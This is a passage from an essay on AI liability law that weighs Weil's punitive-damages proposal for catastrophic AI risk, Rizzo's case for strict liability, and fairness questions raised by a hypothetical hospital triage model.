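In a simplified example, a developer worth $50 billion releases a system with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can't pay more than it is worth, so it expects to pay only $50 million and won't spend $200 million to remove the danger. Suppose the same flaw has a one in ten chance of first causing a near miss that does $100 million of damage. If the court would add $9.5 billion in punitive damages for the near miss, the developer's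 expected payments rise by $950 million, which is the difference between the expected harm and the $50 million it expected to pay. Spending $200 million to remove the danger then becomes worthwhile.

Shavell generally opposes damages that exceed the harm, because they can make companies too cautious. He makes an exception when wrongdoers often escape liability. By his reasoning, a polluter that gets caught one time in four should pay four times the damage when caught. Weil's argument extends this to companies that escape liability because they can't pay.

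A developer might respond by preventing only the near miss. In the example, it could spend $5 million blocking the one kind of accident that leads to lawsuits and leave the larger danger in place. Weil accepts that this is a real problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. This restriction seems right, but to apply it, a court must know quite a lot about how the system fails.

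Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the chance in the example were one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the punitive award would be $95 million instead of $9.5 billion, and experts can easily disagree by that much. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, Weil acknowledges that current American law greatly limits punitive damages and that his recommendations are controversial. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he disagrees with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over.

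Weil's critics have the better argument about the worst outcomes, since a regulator can act before any near miss occurs, and some catastrophes may come without one. But the 2026 intrusions show that near misses happen. Even a punitive award much smaller than the formula implies would give developers a reason to investigate early warnings instead of resuming the tests.

### When nobody knows the figures

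Every result about the triage case depends on four probabilities that a real court wouldn't have. If the developer's fix reduced the chance of harm to 2 percent instead of 1, the total when only the developer acts would be $32,000, and the hospital would become the cheaper avoider. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises Professor Rizzo's argument that the whole approach fails because technology changes and nobody can measure social cost objectively, so courts can't reliably identify the cheaper avoider. Rizzo prefers strict liability because it is simpler and more certain.

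Rizzo is right that courts shouldn't pretend to calculate these sums case by case. Under strict liability, a court has to measure only the loss, and the liable party can work out which precautions are worthwhile. But the simplicity of strict liability doesn't settle whether the developer or the hospital should bear it. A sensible way to decide with poor information is to ask which of them is better placed to find out the figures and act on them. The developer is better placed to deal with a defect that appears in its own tests, and the hospital to decide how many nurses work a night shift.

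### Paying without having done wrong

The efficient rule may make a blameless company pay. Suppose the triage developer tested its model as well as anyone could, and the hospital recklessly cut review to save money. If fixing the model is still the cheaper remedy, because one fix serves hundreds of hospitals, the rule may require the developer to pay for everything and the hospital to pay nothing, even though the hospital behaved worse.

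Shavell recognises that people care about corrective justice, the idea that wrongdoers should compensate those they harm, but usually leaves it out of the analysis for convenience. He points out that economists could count people's desire for fairness as part of their welfare. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the hospital's patients have more than a preference for seeing a reckless hospital pay. They think it owes them something, and would think so even if most people didn't care.

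The objection is weaker when the payment isn't a judgment about fault. A demolition company that uses dynamite carefully still has to pay for a neighbour's broken windows, and few people take this as an accusation. The payment is a cost of doing dangerous work for profit. A developer that sells a useful but imperfect model can reasonably bear the same kind of cost, provided it can include that cost in the price. It would be unfair to tell the public that the developer was "100 percent at fault" in order to make it pay.

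Excusing the hospital from liability is harder to justify. One solution is to make the developer and hospital jointly and severally liable, and require a reckless hospital to reimburse the developer for part of the damages. This would also give the hospital a reason to behave better, but would bring back some of the cost of proving fault.

The economic test can also be unfair to patients because of how it measures L. Courts base damages partly on lost earnings, so L is larger when the injured person is well paid. In the triage case, nurse review after the fix is worth its cost only if L exceeds $1,200,000. This might be true at a hospital in a rich district but not at one in a poor district, even though their patients face the same chance of dying. A legislature that uses this test to set safety duties should value each patient's life equally, whatever courts later award in damages.
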